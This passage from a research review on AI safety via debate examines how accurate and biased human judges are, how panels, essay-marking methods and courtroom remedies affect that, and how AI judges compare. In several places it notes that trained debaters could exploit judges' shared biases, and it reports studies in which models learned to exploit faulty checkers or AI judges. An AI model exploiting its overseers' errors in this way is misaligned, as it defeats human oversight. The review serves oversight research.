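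The table shows the number of verdicts training would need, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect judge. The columns are calculated from the estimate of 8.6 points and both ends of its confidence interval, assuming that only the wrong side benefits from the shift.

| Accuracy before the shift | No shift | 2.9 points | 8.6 points | 14.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) | 43 | 113 | Wrong side favoured | Wrong side favoured |
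| 70.1% (Rahman and colleagues) | 6.2 | 8.5 | 19 | 72 |
| 82% (implied by 70% agreement) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 88% (Khan and colleagues) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The same bias has a much larger effect when judges are less accurate. A 14.2-point drop in accuracy multiplies the number of verdicts needed by about 2.5 for judges who start at 88% and by about 12 for those who start at 70.1%. Subtracting a fixed number of points probably exaggerates the effect on accurate judges, who may be harder to sway. On the other hand, trained debaters may find tactics that work better than the four in the detective experiment.

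Average accuracy can also be above 50% when the wrong side usually wins on some questions. After a debate, Carro and colleagues' judges were right 70.2% of the time if they had started with a true general belief and 44.4% if they had started with a false one. About half started with the false belief. If more than 78% had, as might happen with a popular misconception, overall accuracy would have fallen below 50% without any manipulation. The 44.4% comes from only 45 people, so this threshold is very uncertain.

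### How the estimate compares with training experiments

Experiments with faulty automatic checkers provide a partial test of these formulas. They train a model on problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A program or an AI model checks the answers, and the model being trained earns a reward for each answer that passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the checker makes mistakes.

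The evidence supports the prediction that random errors reverse learning only when wrong answers earn more than right ones. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code and added random errors to its rewards. Its accuracy rose when correct programs were more likely to earn a reward than incorrect ones, and fell when they were less likely to. Random errors also lowered performance when learning went in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi report that their model scored between 14.6 and 16.0 with errors equivalent to those of a judge who is right 65% of the time, compared with 20.8 without errors. More training might have closed some of this gap.

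The formula predicts the effect of noise less well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 76% to 72%, although the formula implies that the model needed 25 times as many verdicts. Another model's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed, whereas the formula predicts only slower learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found large differences between models. Replacing up to 30% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer did little harm in most cases. Above 30%, the effect depended on the model and the subject.

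Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review suggests that accuracy above 50% is not always enough. Judges that were right 81% of the time or less made a model worse than it had been before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. By the formula, a judge with 81% accuracy should need only 2.6 times as many verdicts as a perfect one. A likely explanation is that the judges' errors followed patterns that the model could learn. In a controlled example, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" left a model with 0.6% accuracy on arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

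Errors made by people can also be harder to correct than random ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and found mistakes in 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones. In separate tests on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys, methods meant to compensate for noise barely helped. Some of these methods assume that errors are random, but the mistakes in the answer keys depended on the question.

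Zhu and Kang also question earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answers. They found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in a dataset used to support those claims were correct. Their own error rates do not fit directly into the formula for debate, because a faulty answer key still rejects most wrong answers, while a wrong verdict in a debate always rewards the wrong side.

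### Which findings from other fields carry over

Agreement beyond chance transfers more easily to AI debate than raw agreement does, because it corrects for conferences rejecting most papers. When each side wins half the debates, 2a − 1 equals kappa, so training needs 1/kappa times as many verdicts as it would with a perfect judge. If debate judges had the NeurIPS committees' kappa of about 0.33, the formula would put their accuracy at 79%, and training would need three times as many verdicts. With the journal reviewers' average kappa of 0.17, accuracy would be 71% and training would need about six times as many.

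These conversions treat peer review as if every paper had a right verdict. Much of reviewers' disagreement is about quality, and knowing the work well does not remove it. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time. By contrast, Khan and colleagues' judges were right 88% of the time about stories they could not read. If their errors were independent, two of them would agree on 79% of questions, a kappa of 0.58. Peer review and essay marking are therefore better guides to debates about the merits of a proposal than to debates that a verified quotation can settle.

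Criminal trials are a closer match for factual debates, since two sides argue in front of people who usually have no special knowledge of the case. Spencer used ratings of the strength of the evidence to estimate that lay juries were right in 83% to 85% of cases and professional judges in 87% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Juries convicted an estimated 20% to 25% of defendants who were not guilty, while judges would have convicted 37% to 39%, but juries seemed more likely to acquit the guilty. These estimates are uncertain, and because a jury's verdict is a group decision, they don't show how accurate a single juror would be.

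Experience did not help in the detective experiment either. People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others, and those who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not. But general experience of judging and a trial judge's legal training are both different from knowing the subject of a debate. A lay judge on a technical question may still be less consistent than expert examiners and reviewers, unless the debate provides evidence the judge can check.

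Estimates of bias are the hardest to carry over to AI debate, because students, authors and tournament debaters do not train against their judges on the scale that AI debaters would. Research in the older fields can identify weaknesses to test, such as a preference for longer answers, but the size of each bias may change once debaters learn to exploit it or opponents learn to expose it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on answers from the model being trained, at both the start and the end of training. For debate, that would mean measuring judges' accuracy again on trained debaters' arguments.

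## Combining the verdicts of several judges

A developer who cannot find better judges can combine several people's verdicts on each debate. This reduces random error, but it can also strengthen an error that most of the judges share.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the late 18th century when a majority is more accurate than its members. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

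Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If five judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, that four are right 25.9%, and that all five are right 7.8%. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time. If they are each right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

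The table applies the formula to accuracy figures from the debate experiments.

| Accuracy of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| 70.1% (Rahman and colleagues) | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| 88% (Khan and colleagues) | 96.0% | 98.6% |

Weak judges gain slowly. It would take about 40 judges with 60% accuracy to reach 90%.

These figures also assume that every question is equally hard. If judges were instead right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half, they would still average 60%. A majority of five would then be right 94% of the time on the easier half and 32% on the harder half, or 63% overall. Larger panels would do worse. A very large one would get almost every easier question right and almost every harder one wrong, so it would be right about half the time, less often than a single judge.

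### How correlated errors shrink a panel

When judges give scores, the Spearman-Brown formula describes the benefit of averaging. If R is the reliability of one judge's scores, the reliability of the average of n judges is

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

Individual NeurIPS reviewers had a reliability of 0.46, so the average of three reviewers' scores would have a reliability of 0.72 under the Spearman-Brown formula. Like Condorcet's theorem, the formula requires independent errors.

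Errors are rarely independent, because judges read the same arguments and often have similar backgrounds. If each judge's error has variance v and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n judges has an error variance of

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

*SLMJury* (2026) uses this relationship to explain why panels of AI judges that share most of their mistakes barely improve on the best single judge. With m independent judges, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

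m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between judges' errors (r) is 0.3, five judges are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 3.3 (1/r).

The effective number measures how much noise remains in an average, but it does not determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose five judges with 60% accuracy all make the same choice on a random 30% of questions and decide independently on the rest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the majority is right 66% of the time. In the earlier example with easier and harder questions, the correlation is only 0.17, yet the majority is right 63% of the time. The majority does worse there because the errors are concentrated on questions that most judges get wrong.

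### Several examiners for one essay

Walland and Benton (2026) tested averaging in essay marking in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. They had five examiners mark each of 150 GCSE English essays. To save time, the examiners chose only a broad level for each of two criteria, instead of an exact mark within the level. Walland and Benton then calculated how reliable the marks were with one to five examiners per essay, and how strongly those marks correlated with the same pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

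| Markers per essay | Reliability | Spearman-Brown prediction from one marker | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The close match in reliability is unsurprising, because Walland and Benton estimated reliability with a similar model of variance. The correlation with the other essay is a more independent check. In theory, it should rise with the square root of reliability, from 0.62 with one marker to 0.74 with five, which is close to the observed 0.73. The improvement slows after the second or third marker.

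Walland and Benton note that recent studies have found smaller benefits from double marking than older ones did, but that it may help more in some subjects than in others. One reason to expect this is that, by the Spearman-Brown formula, a second marker adds less when a single marker is already reliable. Adding a second marker raises a reliability of 0.63 to 0.77, but raises a reliability of 0.90, which a single marker might reach on short factual questions, only to 0.95.

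Averaging can also make junior examiners at least as useful as a senior one. Data from OCR, an English exam board, cover 10,786 planted scripts from 724 exam papers between 2015 and 2018. Each script had a definitive mark and marks from at least five ordinary examiners. In subjects outside science, mathematics and modern languages, the average of the ordinary examiners' marks had a mean correlation of 0.771 with candidates' results in other exams, compared with 0.744 for the definitive mark. In science and mathematics the gap was 0.005.

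The simplest explanation is that averaging removed noise that the definitive mark still contained. Junior examiners may also respond more to signs of general ability, which would raise the correlation without making the marks more accurate for that subject.

### Votes among debate judges

Of the human debate experiments described so far, only those by Carro and colleagues have results on voting. After the experiments, they sorted individual answers from three of them into 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate. Everyone had answered before any discussion. The confidence-weighted vote gave more weight to judges who reported more confidence.

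| | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Individual judges in the three experiments | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Both votes improved by 19.4 points, a statistically significant gain. But these gains compare groups before and after a debate, so most of the improvement comes from the debate itself. The last row, calculated from the separate results of the three experiments, gives a rough comparison with single judges. After the debate, the majority vote was about 4 points more accurate than an individual. This is almost exactly what Condorcet's formula predicts, since a majority of three independent judges who are each 58.6% accurate would be right 62.8% of the time.

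The 62.5% comes from only 72 groups, so its margin of error is about 11 points. The individual figure also includes people who were not in any group. Weighting by confidence changed the result for a net total of two groups, which is too few to tell whether it is better than a simple majority.

Voting helped most where judges were already well informed. In groups of three where most members began with the true general belief about the technology, the majority vote after the debate was right 83.3% of the time, compared with about 70% for individuals with that belief. In groups where most members began with the false belief, the majority vote was right 41.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for individuals who began with the false belief.

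### What discussion adds

In one of these experiments, 127 judges also discussed the debate online in groups of two to four. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. Judges did not have to agree. Six switched from the wrong answer to the right one and seven switched the other way, so accuracy barely changed. In another experiment, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three correct answers that could easily be due to chance.

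An experiment at a public event in Buenos Aires seems to contradict this. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The experiment had three stages:

1. Everyone answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each.
2. Groups of five had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions.
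3. Everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. A second chance to think does not explain the gain, because answers to questions the groups had not discussed improved by less than 3%.

Four groups can be more accurate than 1,400 individuals because averaging the individuals' answers removes nearly all the noise but leaves the bias. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' initial answers. Discussion also made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups, so combining people from separate groups was especially useful. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers.

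Navajas and colleagues' results differ less from Carro and colleagues' than they seem to. In the Navajas study, one group's agreed answer was not significantly more accurate than the average of five independent answers, and two groups were no better than ten individuals. The large advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined the answers of several groups. Carro and colleagues did not test this kind of combination after discussion.

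The tasks also differed. Nobody was trying to mislead the crowd in Buenos Aires, and its members could contribute different knowledge. Someone might know the height of a nearby building, for example, and help the group estimate the Eiffel Tower's. Carro and colleagues' judges had all read the same debate on a subject few of them knew. When some numerical guesses are too high and others too low, a group can also settle on a better value between them, which isn't possible when choosing between two statements.

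Evidence from peer review suggests that discussion can make judges less independent. The two NeurIPS committees in 2014 agreed less than independent reviewing would predict, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other. Each committee's three reviewers were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, according to the Spearman-Brown formula applied in reverse to the committees' correlation of 0.55. The estimate is rough, but its whole range is below two. If discussion was the cause, a conference that wants independent views should record scores before reviewers see one another's comments. The scores do not measure whether discussion made the decisions better or worse.

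### The cost in judge hours

Panels multiply the human work. Walland and Benton partly avoided this by making each judgement quicker. Ordinary marking took about 8.9 minutes per essay, and choosing only levels took 3.1. Marking 1,000 essays would take about 149 hours with one ordinary marker per essay and 157 hours with three quick ones. The three quick marks combined had a correlation of 0.71 with marks on the other essay, compared with 0.63 for the single ordinary mark. These times leave out training and monitoring, and the quick marks came from an experiment in which no pupil's grade was at stake.

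A debate judge can save time in the same way only by reading less of the debate. A majority vote of three can still need fewer than three verdicts, because the third judge is necessary only if the first two disagree. If the judges are independent and each is right 88% of the time, the first two disagree in 21% of debates, so the average is 2.2 verdicts per debate. At 60% accuracy, the average is 2.5. Discussion takes more time, since three people who talk for three to ten minutes add 9 to 30 minutes of judge time, plus the coordinator's time.

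Even a small panel may be a poor use of judges' time when the verdicts are used to train an AI system. By the earlier estimate, judges who are right 60% of the time must give 25 times as many verdicts as a perfect judge. A majority vote of five such judges is right 68% of the time, so training would need only 7.5 times as many debates as with a perfect judge. But each debate would take five verdicts, which makes 37.5 times as many verdicts in total. Spreading the judges over separate debates takes fewer verdicts because training already averages out random errors, while a majority vote treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Rewarding debaters by their share of the votes would keep that information and remove most of the disadvantage. This comparison counts only judges' time, so panels look better if producing a debate takes a lot of time or money.

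The balance also changes when a single verdict has serious consequences, such as one on whether to rely on an AI system's research paper, because later verdicts will not average out a mistake. UK AISI similarly asks whether giving individual judges more time to reflect improves alignment after accounting for the smaller amount of training data.

### Diverse panels and shared bias

More verdicts do not help when judges share a bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that a debate protocol must instead ask people different questions.

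A majority vote can enlarge a bias that judges share. In the detective experiment, judges chose the debater with the altered style 58.6% of the time on average, 8.6 points above an even split. If that rate held in every debate and judges erred independently, a majority of five would choose that debater 66% of the time, nearly doubling the bias to 16 points.

Mixing different kinds of judges could help if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a misleading argument fools 80% of one kind of judge and 20% of another. It would win a majority of five judges of the first kind 94% of the time, but it would win only 35% of the time on a panel with two judges of the first kind and three of the second. However, training a debater against the mixed panel would reward arguments that fool both kinds. The panel therefore protects against tricks that work on a minority of its members, but much less against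 a preference that nearly everyone has.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata's case for diverse panels is theoretical. Carro and colleagues varied diversity only among AI judges, and none of the human experiments described here compared how diverse and uniform panels judge trained debaters. It is also unclear which differences between people would matter, since judges with different politics or nationalities may all trust longer arguments.

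The detective experiment is weak evidence that differences in how people reason could be useful. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, judges who based their verdict on inconsistencies in the debate chose the altered side in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for the others. Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, and their verdicts may have shaped the reasons they gave. If the difference is real, such judges would help a panel only if they formed a majority or could persuade the rest.

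Unanimity is also weaker evidence when somebody may have manipulated the whole panel. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts that a powerful outsider can force to agree, and shows that the best defence is a rule that refuses to convict on a unanimous verdict. A debater could also produce a unanimous verdict with an argument that fools every judge. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would all agree in only about 9% of debates. If they agreed much more often than that, it would suggest that the questions are easier than expected or that the judges share an error. Developers could find out which by giving some of the unanimous cases to experts who have more time.

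## Changing how each judge works

Some remedies are meant to improve each judge's verdict by changing the judge's task, preparation or information, rather than by adding judges to a panel. Most of them come from exam boards and courts, and researchers have tried very few of them in AI debates.

### Comparing instead of scoring

In comparative judgement, examiners compare two essays at a time and choose the better one instead of giving marks. A statistical model then uses many such choices to place the essays on a scale. The method is meant to reduce the effect of differences in severity, because a harsh examiner and a lenient one can still prefer the same essay.

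The usual model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each essay a strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose examiners compare three essays, A, B and C, in pairs, 15 times per pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly. They predict that A beats B in 4/6 of comparisons (10 out of 15), B beats C in 2/3 (also 10), and A beats C in 4/5 (12). The model treats the five times that B beat A as noise. If nobody had compared A with C, the model would still predict from the other results that A beats C 80% of the time.

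Walland and Benton tested quick marking by several examiners. They also had 15 examiners compare 100 random pairs each from a separate set of 150 essays, and rank packs of ten essays from a third set. They left out one examiner whose judgements did not fit the model.

| Method | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with marks for another essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary mark | 149 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 |
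| Three quick marks | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ranking, 3 packs per essay | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 4 comparisons per essay | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 10 comparisons per essay | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| About 19 comparisons per essay | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Comparing each essay about 19 times predicted marks for the other essay significantly better than ordinary marking did, but took nearly four times as long. Three quick marks did about as well as ten comparisons in half the time. The differences between the three newer methods could be due to chance, and their reliability figures are not strictly comparable because the scales differ.

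Ofqual ran a similar test on history. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin had 12 to 15 examiners put 60 answers to each of three AS questions in order, once by comparing pairs and once by ranking the whole set against sample answers of known quality. Another team had marked the same answers in the ordinary way. The three methods produced similar orders, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94.

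Those correlations describe group averages, which hide much of the disagreement between individuals. Individual examiners' orders correlated with the principal examiner's at an average of only 0.57 when marking and 0.59 when ranking, so neither method made individuals noticeably more consistent than the other did.

The benefit of comparative judgement seems to come mostly from pooling many people's opinions, not from comparing essays side by side. In an experiment described by Holmes and colleagues, Benton and Gallacher took marks that 17 examiners had given to a set of English essays and turned them into artificial comparisons. The winner of each pair was whichever essay one of the examiners had marked higher. These artificial comparisons predicted pupils' results in related tests at least as well as real comparisons did.

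Comparative judgement has even less to add to an ordinary AI debate, where the judge already chooses between two answers. It could be more useful for ranking many research proposals or other outputs that have no single right answer.

### Inflated reliability figures

Some comparative judgement software is adaptive, meaning it uses earlier results to pair essays of apparently similar quality. This should save time, since examiners learn little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one. But an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck will then mostly be compared with strong essays, and rarely with the weaker ones that could reveal the mistake. This luck spreads the scores further apart, and the usual reliability formula counts some of that extra spread as real differences in quality.

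*The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* (Bramley, 2015) criticised the high reliability figures reported for adaptive designs. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) then tested this criticism on real English essays. The adaptive design gave a reliability of 0.97, but the figure was 0.82 when examiners compared every essay in a subset with every other. A non-adaptive design gave only 0.70, yet its scale correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

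According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), the criticism led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and led No More Marking, the largest platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. The Cambridge and Ofqual experiments used random pairs, so they avoided this problem.

### Scoring guides and checklists

A scoring guide tells judges what to reward, and a checklist reminds them to consider each point. Both aim to reduce noise from differing interpretations and oversights. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* distinguishes procedural mistakes and lapses of concentration from legitimate disagreements about what an answer shows or what the question is supposed to assess. A checklist might prevent some of the mistakes, and a clearer guide might settle some of the disagreements.

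More detailed guidance does not always help. Walland and Benton note that detailed mark schemes, training and monitoring have improved essay marking less than exam boards hoped. In Ofqual's history experiment, examiners who ranked answers using a diagram of the qualities of a good answer agreed about as well as examiners who used a mark scheme.

Courtroom judges face a task closer to AI debate. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, gave American judges a case in which a barrel fell from a hoist and injured a passer-by. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time. Of 100,000 barrels, 90 carelessly secured ones and 999 properly secured ones would fall, so the chance that carelessness caused the accident is 90/1,089, or 8.3%. Only about 40% of the judges chose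 the correct range, 0–25%, and about as many chose 76–100%.

Detailed rules may encourage more careful thought. When Guthrie and colleagues told judges that an appeal court had upheld a decision, 81.5% said they would have expected the court to uphold it, compared with 27.8% of judges told that the court had overturned it. But when judges ruled on whether police had sufficient grounds to search a car, knowing that the search had uncovered drugs made no significant difference (27.7% approved the search, compared with 23.9% of judges who did not know). Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the intricate law on searches made judges reason step by step. However, the first question asked for a prediction and the second for a ruling, which could explain the contrast instead.

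They proposed that courts give judges more time, feedback and statistical training, require written reasons more often, and use scripts, checklists and tests with several factors. They cite no trials of these measures in court. Their closest evidence comes from medicine, where a computerised reminder system reduced unsafe diagnostic plans from 45.2% to 32.7%. They also warn that factors can overlap, that judges can apply a list mechanically, and that some judges consider only a few of the factors. Written reasons take time, and their effects are mixed. In one experiment, written reasons improved answers to analytical questions, such as the length of the Amazon, but worsened judgements that depend on intuition, such as which advertisement people would prefer.

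*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests asking debate judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, but does not test this. With a fixed checklist, training could reward debaters for appearing to satisfy each item even when they don't.

### Training markers

Exam boards try to reduce differences in how severely examiners mark and how they interpret the mark scheme through standardisation, which uses marked sample answers and sometimes a meeting to explain the scheme. Examiners have to spend time on this before marking starts.

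Giving examiners sample answers or holding meetings for them has had mixed results. In one experiment that Tisi and colleagues review, three groups of 15 experienced examiners marked the same 150 GCSE English answers. The group without sample answers was no less accurate than the two groups with them. But examiners who saw answers from the middle of each level marked more harshly than those who saw answers that only just reached it, as *Tools for the trade* also reports. In a second experiment, on history, holding a meeting did not affect consistency, and neither did the style of the meeting.

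Samples worked better in psychology, where they made both new and experienced examiners more accurate in a group of 24. Adding a face-to-face meeting helped little more. In another study of English marking, training seemed to make some experienced examiners too cautious to use the highest and lowest marks.

Debate judges may have more to learn than experienced examiners do. Khan and colleagues' judges practised for five weeks, but none of the human debate experiments described so far compared trained judges with untrained ones.

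### Monitoring with planted cases

Exam boards use planted answers to measure disagreement and to catch examiners whose standards drift during marking. Tisi and colleagues explain that this is more reliable than the older method, in which a senior examiner re-marks scripts with the first examiner's marks visible, because those marks influence the senior examiner.

Developers could test judges by hiding debates with known answers among their ordinary work. If these made up 5% of the work, a judge would need to decide 400 debates to provide 20 test verdicts. For a judge with 80% accuracy, an estimate from 20 verdicts would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the test would catch only very poor judges. Pooling 20 verdicts from each of 100 judges would reduce the margin for their average accuracy to about 2 points.

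Planted cases can reveal a bias that all the judges share, because their correct answers are set independently of the judges. This works only if the planted debates contain the tactics that exploit the bias, so developers would need to keep adding recent debates from the systems in training.

### Correcting for severity

An exam board can adjust a harsh examiner's marks afterwards instead of retraining the examiner. The simplest correction subtracts the difference between that examiner's average mark and everyone else's. Holmes and colleagues report that, in Benton and Gallacher's study, statistical adjustments of this kind moderately improved how well essay marks predicted other results. The correction requires no extra judging, but examiners must receive comparable work, or it will penalise pupils whose examiner happened to receive strong essays.

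The simple version can also do harm when each judge sees few cases. In the 2014 NeurIPS reviews, severity had a variance of 0.24, while quality and the remainder together had a variance of 2.55. If a reviewer scores six randomly chosen papers, chance differences between those papers and in the reviewer's opinions of them give the average a variance of 2.55/6, or about 0.43. Subtracting that average would add more noise than it removed. A reviewer would need to score about 11 papers for the correction to remove as much noise as it added. More careful methods avoid this problem by adjusting scores only partially when there is little data.

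In AI debate, severity correction would matter only if judges scored each debater separately and developers compared scores from different judges.

### Hiding identities and swapping the order

Hiding names targets bias about who is speaking and takes almost no effort. Huber and colleagues' experiment with a Nobel laureate's name suggests this can make a large difference. But removing the name does not hide everything. Tisi and colleagues cite the objection that handwriting, content and style of language still reveal things about an exam candidate.

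The same approach can keep other distracting information from a judge. Guthrie and colleagues describe an experiment in which an absurd demand for $10 million at a settlement conference influenced the damages that judges awarded. They suggest having one judge manage a case and another decide it. In AI debate, the equivalent would be to keep the person giving the verdict from knowing which answer the developers or the AI system favour.

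Speaking order needs a different solution because someone has to go first. Developers can choose the order at random, which adds no work and turns a consistent advantage into random noise. They can also hold each debate twice, once in each order, and average the verdicts. This doubles the work for judges and debaters, because a reply written for one order may not make sense in the other.

Balancing the speaking order prevents it from favouring one answer, but does not make judges better at finding the truth. In the detective experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If order caused that whole gap, balancing it would leave judges right only 52% of the time. Assuming verdicts in the two orders were independent, keeping only debates where both orders produced the same winner would raise accuracy to just 54% and discard more than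 half the debates.

### Pointing judges to evidence they can check

Another possible remedy is to direct judges' attention to evidence instead of style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports that, among the 242 people who explained their verdicts in the detective experiment, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time. Those who relied on other factors, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time.

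This is only a correlation. People who mentioned physical evidence may have read more carefully, or may have judged stories in which that evidence clearly pointed to the culprit. A proper test would tell a randomly chosen group of judges to focus on physical evidence and compare their accuracy with the other judges' accuracy.

The advice would be easy to give, but debaters might respond by making weak claims sound like physical evidence. Verified quotations give stronger protection because software checks them.

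### Asking less of the judge

Debate theory offers a different approach, which is to reduce how much the judge has to examine. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits, or binary digits, a judge must read to settle a debate correctly. Their method uses a form of cross-examination:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation.
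2. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to one step whose result does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which step Bob chose, looks up its result and two inputs, and checks that step alone.

The number of bits the judge reads is at most

log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a calculation with a million steps, Bob needs 20 bits to identify one of them, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more. For a trillion steps, the judge reads 43 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge can read similarly few bits for every problem that an efficient debate can solve. They also prove that if an answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits.

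The original debate proposal already ended with the judge checking one small fact. The new result shows that the judge can also skip nearly all the transcript. With the time saved, several experts could check the disputed step. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a judge who checks the step correctly. Reading less does not correct a judge's bias, and a debater could choose the step that the judge is likely to get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list testing with real language models as an open problem.

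Many questions do not break down into exact logical steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for claims that depend on many pieces of evidence. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. Alice loses if her opponent, Bob, shows that small errors in these would overturn her conclusion. Bob can instead choose one of the smaller claims to examine, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

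Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If she said only 50 papers supported the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore forbids arguments this fragile.

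With three levels of claims like this, each run would have at least a one in 64 chance of exposing a lie. About 190 runs, with the human judging one claim in each, would expose it with 95% probability. Checking every claim at the lowest level would take about 970,000 (99³) judgements.

The mathematics treats the human's answers as correct. If one adverse verdict were enough to defeat Alice, a judge with a random error rate of 1% would wrongly reject at least one of 190 true claims about 85% of the time. A real version would need to tolerate some mistakes or have several people check each adverse verdict.

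### How strong the evidence is

| Remedy | Error targeted | Evidence | Tested with AI debaters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative judgement | Severity | Good for essays, but most of the gain comes from using many judges | No |
| Scoring guides and checklists | Differing interpretations, oversights, reliance on intuition | Mixed for exams, some support from medicine, proposals only for courts | No |
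| Training | Severity, differing interpretations | Mixed | Not separately from other changes |
| Planted cases | Poor or drifting judges, shared bias | Widely used in exams, but essay marking remains noisy | No |
| Severity correction | Severity | Moderate gains for essays | No, and of no use for two-way verdicts |
| Hiding identities | Bias about who is speaking | Strong in one peer review experiment | No |
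| Random or swapped order | Bias from speaking order | Follows from the design, but does not make judges more discerning | Not with human judges |
| Directing judges to physical evidence | Attention to style or weak clues | Correlation only | Not as an instruction |
| Verified quotations | Invented facts | Supported by tests with an AI judge | Yes |
| Checking one disputed step or claim | Overload from long arguments | Mathematical proof under ideal conditions | No |

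## Using AI systems as judges

Most of the remedies tested on human judges still require a person, whose time is expensive, to read the debate. An AI judge would remove that need. For example, Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from AI models.

### Cost, speed and consistency

Human verdicts are slow as well as expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that developers usually collect them in advance, so the model may no longer give the answers that were judged by the time the verdicts are used in training. An AI judge can assess each new answer immediately. Developers can also set it to give nearly the same verdict every time it sees the same case.

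However, consistency does not reduce bias. Copies of one AI judge tend to make the same mistakes, and debaters can learn to exploit them, as they did in the experiments on debate training.

An AI judge also depends on human judgement, because developers need a standard to train it or check it against. If people overrate long answers, an AI judge that copies them perfectly will too, and a test that uses their verdicts as the standard will mark this error as correct. An answer key would avoid the problem, but only for questions that people can already settle. AI judges can also add their own errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research in which strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing.

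### Scoring debate speeches

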